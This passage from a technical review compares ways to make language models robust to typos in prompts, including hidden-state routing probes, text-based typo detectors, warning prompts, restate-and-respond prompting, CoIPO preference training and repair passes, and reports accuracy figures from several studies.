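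To check whether the probe chose useful questions, Lee and Lee compared TACoT with a router that randomly picked the same number of questions for reasoning. They used only the 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly without typos, so reasoning could not improve the answers to the clean versions. With typos in 5% of syllables, the two routers differed by only −0.09 to +0.27 points. At 25%, TACoT led by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The probe's choices therefore matter mainly when the text has many typos.

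The routing also worked on 8,011 Korean maths problems, although the probe was trained only on general-knowledge questions. On misspelt problems, TACoT kept 85% to 97% of the gain from always reasoning. It also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean problems by 3.7 points, which suggests that the probe wrongly flagged many of them. The extra reasoning used more tokens.

Letting the model reason before it answers can cost about as much as repairing the input first. At the earlier prices, a 280-token response that includes reasoning costs the same as a repair pass followed by an 8-token answer. In the Korean tests, reasoning raised accuracy on every kind of typo. KoGEC, a separate corrector, lowered accuracy in most cases, though the model might have done better correcting the typos itself.

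### Routing without access to the model's internal states

TACoT needs the model's hidden states, which companies generally don't provide when they offer a model as an online service. Lee and Lee acknowledge that this rules out the most common way of using language models. They also ran their probe tests only on models with up to 7.8 billion parameters.

A probe that predicts failure might avoid more second passes than one that detects typos, since many typos do no harm. Garg and Beck trained a failure probe on the hidden state after the first block of layers, before the model had written anything. Its average AUROC was 0.78 across several kinds of damage, including deleted words and irrelevant sentences. Checking the 10% of damaged inputs that the probe rated riskiest caught 2.6 times as many failures as checking a random 10%. This probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, so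 it doesn't help users of an online service.

A detector can work from the text instead. Zhu and colleagues combined three signals of a corrupted word: whether it was rare, whether a small language model gave it a low probability, and whether the tokenizer split it into unusually many pieces. Together, the signals identified corrupted words with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of flagged words that were corrupted with the share of corrupted words that were flagged. Token splitting alone scored 0.70 to 0.75. A developer could use these signals to route questions to a model whose internal states are hidden, although they would miss "now" typed for "not".

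Detecting a typo is easier than correcting it. When Zhu and colleagues added a dictionary-based corrector to the detector, the corrector restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any of eight combinations of model and task, and it fell significantly in one. This is a reason to send a flagged question to a stronger model or ask the user about it rather than rewriting it automatically.

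### Warning the model about typos

The alternative that takes the least compute is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "The question may contain typing errors." This adds a few input tokens and leaves the question unchanged, but it has performed poorly.

Leaving aside missing spaces, Lee and Lee's warning changed accuracy on misspelt Korean exam questions by between −1.1 and +0.8 points. For every kind of typo, it raised A.X-3.1 Light's accuracy and lowered Qwen3-4B's. On clean maths problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 18.0%, while the other three models lost at most 1.3 points. Lee and Lee don't explain Qwen3-4B's drop, but it shows that developers should test even a harmless-looking warning on clean questions.

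Zhu and colleagues' warning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in all four of their tests. On yes/no questions with wrong-key typos, accuracy fell from 73% to 58%, compared with 83% on the clean questions.

Warning a model about typos may help little because models often detect them anyway. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested legal questions with a typo in every second, third or fourth word. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt asked only for the multiple-choice answer. Detecting the typos didn't prevent a general drop in accuracy, and the comment could also cause problems for software that expects a single letter.

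### Restating and answering in one run

A model can also correct the question and answer it in the same response. The one-step version of *Rephrase and Respond* uses prompts such as "Restate and elaborate on the inquiry before proceeding with a response." For typos, "elaborate" is risky because the model may add to the question. It would be safer to ask the model to restate the question with only the typing errors corrected.

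This removes only part of the extra compute, because the model still has to write out the question, which takes most of the compute in repair. With a 20-token instruction, the earlier 8-token answer would take 1,260 units, compared with 1,590 for two passes and 240 for no repair. The 2,000-token answer would take 10% more compute than with no repair, compared with 13% more for two passes.

The stronger argument for a single run is that the original question stays in the model's input, so the model can still use it if its restatement is wrong. Zhuo and colleagues tested this one-run design on Qwen3-30B, but with invisible characters in the text, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary typos.

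A separate repair pass can use a cheaper model, and software can check its edits before the answer begins. If one run does both tasks, software can check the restatement only while the model is already writing the answer.

### Training the model to ignore noise

Training requires extra work once, beforehand, instead of on every question. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, describes CoIPO, which adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique that trains a model to prefer one of two responses to the same prompt. CoIPO keeps the correct response fixed and compares prompts instead.

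Each training example uses three prompts: a noisy one, its clean original, and a clean prompt for an unrelated task. Suppose the noisy prompt is "Clasify this review as positive or negative" and the correct answer is "positive". The software puts "positive" after each prompt and records the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token at that point. It then calculates

loss = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ unrelated)

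Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training lowers the loss, so the noisy prompt comes to have nearly the same effect as its clean version. Without the unrelated prompt, the model could achieve this by treating all prompts alike.

Yang et al. trained CoIPO on 25 datasets and tested it on five classification tasks. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts and with CoIN, an earlier contrastive method. The table shows average accuracy (%) on clean instructions and on instructions with DeepWordBug's character edits.

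| Model | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (Llama 7B) | 55.1 → 43.4 | 57.3 → 54.1 | 67.0 → 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.3 → 72.1 | 77.9 → 78.0 | 83.9 → 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.0 → 74.6 | 80.2 → 79.6 | 85.0 → 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.2 → 71.9 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 85.4 → 84.5 |

CoIPO had the highest accuracy throughout, but ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts reduced the harm from typos as much in the Qwen models. Much of CoIPO's lead comes from better performance on clean instructions. It beat CoIN by an average of 5.3 points with Alpaca and 2.0 with Qwen2.5 7B across clean prompts and four kinds of noise. The 72B model without extra training lost more accuracy to character edits than the 7B model did, so size alone didn't protect against them here.

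The training did not consistently harm other abilities. On clean GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5 14B improved from 75.7% to 84.8%, while Alpaca fell from 7.2% to 6.3%. On a programming test, the 7B Qwen model lost 2.8 points and the 14B model gained 6.8.

*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* argues that repair tools add cost and can pass their mistakes on to later stages, but it doesn't compare its training method, CoIPO, with a repair pass. The closest evidence comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who found that a single repair pass with no training reduced the harm from character edits more than representation alignment, another training method, did. The CoIPO tests also added noise to the instructions, not to users' questions.

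### Repair and the models of 2026

A strong reasoning model might not need a separate repair pass. Zhu and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, misspelt prompts with reasoning off and on. The table shows how many points it lost when 10% of words contained a typo.

| Task | Wrong key, no reasoning | Wrong key, reasoning | Swapped letters, no reasoning | Swapped letters, reasoning |
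|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Accuracy on clean prompts was about 91% with and without reasoning, so reasoning brought no general gain to offset the larger losses from typos. The results show that reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 immune to typos, but they are thin evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning amplifies the harm. Each task had only 100 questions, and HellaSwag accounts for most of the difference. Without HellaSwag, the average extra loss with reasoning is 1.7 points for wrong keys and 1.3 for swapped letters, and on PIQA reasoning reduced the harm.

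*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, which use a model to operate software tools. Reasoning models were less robust than non-reasoning ones in most of its scenarios, and they tended to invent information that made the noise seem sensible. The benchmark's noise includes much more than typos, so it supports Zhu and colleagues' finding only generally.

A repair pass could recover some of these losses, but Zhu and colleagues tested repair by a language model only with Llama models. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, calculated from the share of the loss that each method recovered. On clean input, the model's accuracy was 83% on BoolQ and 81% on GSM8K.

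| Method | BoolQ, wrong key | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, wrong key | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Self-repair | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

Self-repair recovered half of the loss on maths problems with wrong-key typos and none on those with swapped letters. On BoolQ, the model scored only 13% with self-repair. Guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ's yes/no questions, which suggests that most of the responses contained no usable answer. Zhu and colleagues report that the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Repairing only the question might have avoided this.

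Using Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the prompts was safer but helped in only one of the four conditions. On a different set of questions, it raised accuracy on BoolQ prompts with wrong-key typos from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean text. It recovered none of the accuracy lost on maths, where typos had lowered it from 69% to 48% or 49%.

Altered numbers may explain part of that failure. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' generator, this one could change digits, which a corrector cannot restore. Among maths problems that four models had solved in their clean form, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. A repair pass for GPT-5.4 would also be unable to restore altered digits in maths problems. It could recover more on the other tasks, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that.
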